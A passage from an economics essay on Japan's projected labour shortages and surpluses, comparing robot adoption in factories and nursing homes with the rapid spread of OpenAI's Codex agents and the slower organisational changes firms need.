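Higher pay would attract some clerks to jobs in construction, factories and elder care. Construction firms and factories can raise wages if customers accept higher prices, but the government sets the prices for nursing homes. Unless it raises them, jobs in elder care could stay unfilled for years despite a surplus of clerks.

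The largest shortage in the table, 3.39 million specialists who put AI and robots to use, is also the least certain. The category includes mechanical engineers and some IT specialists. The ministry expects a surplus of 1.02 million of these specialists in information and communications, but a shortage of 1.25 million in manufacturing. Agents can already do some of these specialists' work, which could shrink the shortage. The ministry thinks faster progress in AI would instead increase demand for them, because more firms would want help using it. The outcome again depends on whether displacement or scale effects are stronger, which can't be determined from studies of welding robots.

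### What still applies

The task-based model works for software agents because it doesn't depend on what a machine looks like. A firm still compares the cost of a person and a machine for each task, and the comparison needs to be this detailed. In OpenAI's results, agents within the company succeeded more than three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing serving code. A single estimate for "researchers" would hide that difference, just as one for "care robots" hides the difference between a bed sensor and a hoist.

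Firms also have to reorganise work around agents, as nursing homes did around lifting machines. Suppose staff spend 30 minutes on each supplier's invoice: 10 minutes reading it and entering the figures, and 20 minutes getting three managers to approve it. An agent that did all the reading and data entry perfectly would save a third of that time. If the firm also let one manager approve routine invoices, and approval then took 5 minutes, it would save more than four fifths. The additional saving comes from changing the approval rules, which the firm would have to do however good the AI model was.

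Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this kind of change to set the pace. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but think that people and organisations will limit the speed of its effects more than technical progress will. They contrast their position with technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies.

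The Codex data give some support to both answers. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, while adoption elsewhere is lower and less even. Outside companies can buy the same tool, so access alone can't explain the difference. OpenAI's staff have unusual advantages, including expert colleagues and little reason to worry about cost. But the number of Codex users rose fivefold within six months, far faster than any robot has spread through Japanese factories or nursing homes.

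Software agents can spread quickly before firms change how they work. More than 10 percent of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week, and 26.6 percent use saved instructions for complicated jobs, so most users do neither. The number of users can multiply within months, but firms may take years to change their approval rules, job descriptions and hiring plans. In Japan, the first visible effect on employment could therefore be that firms hire fewer graduates each April, well before any fall in the number of clerks.
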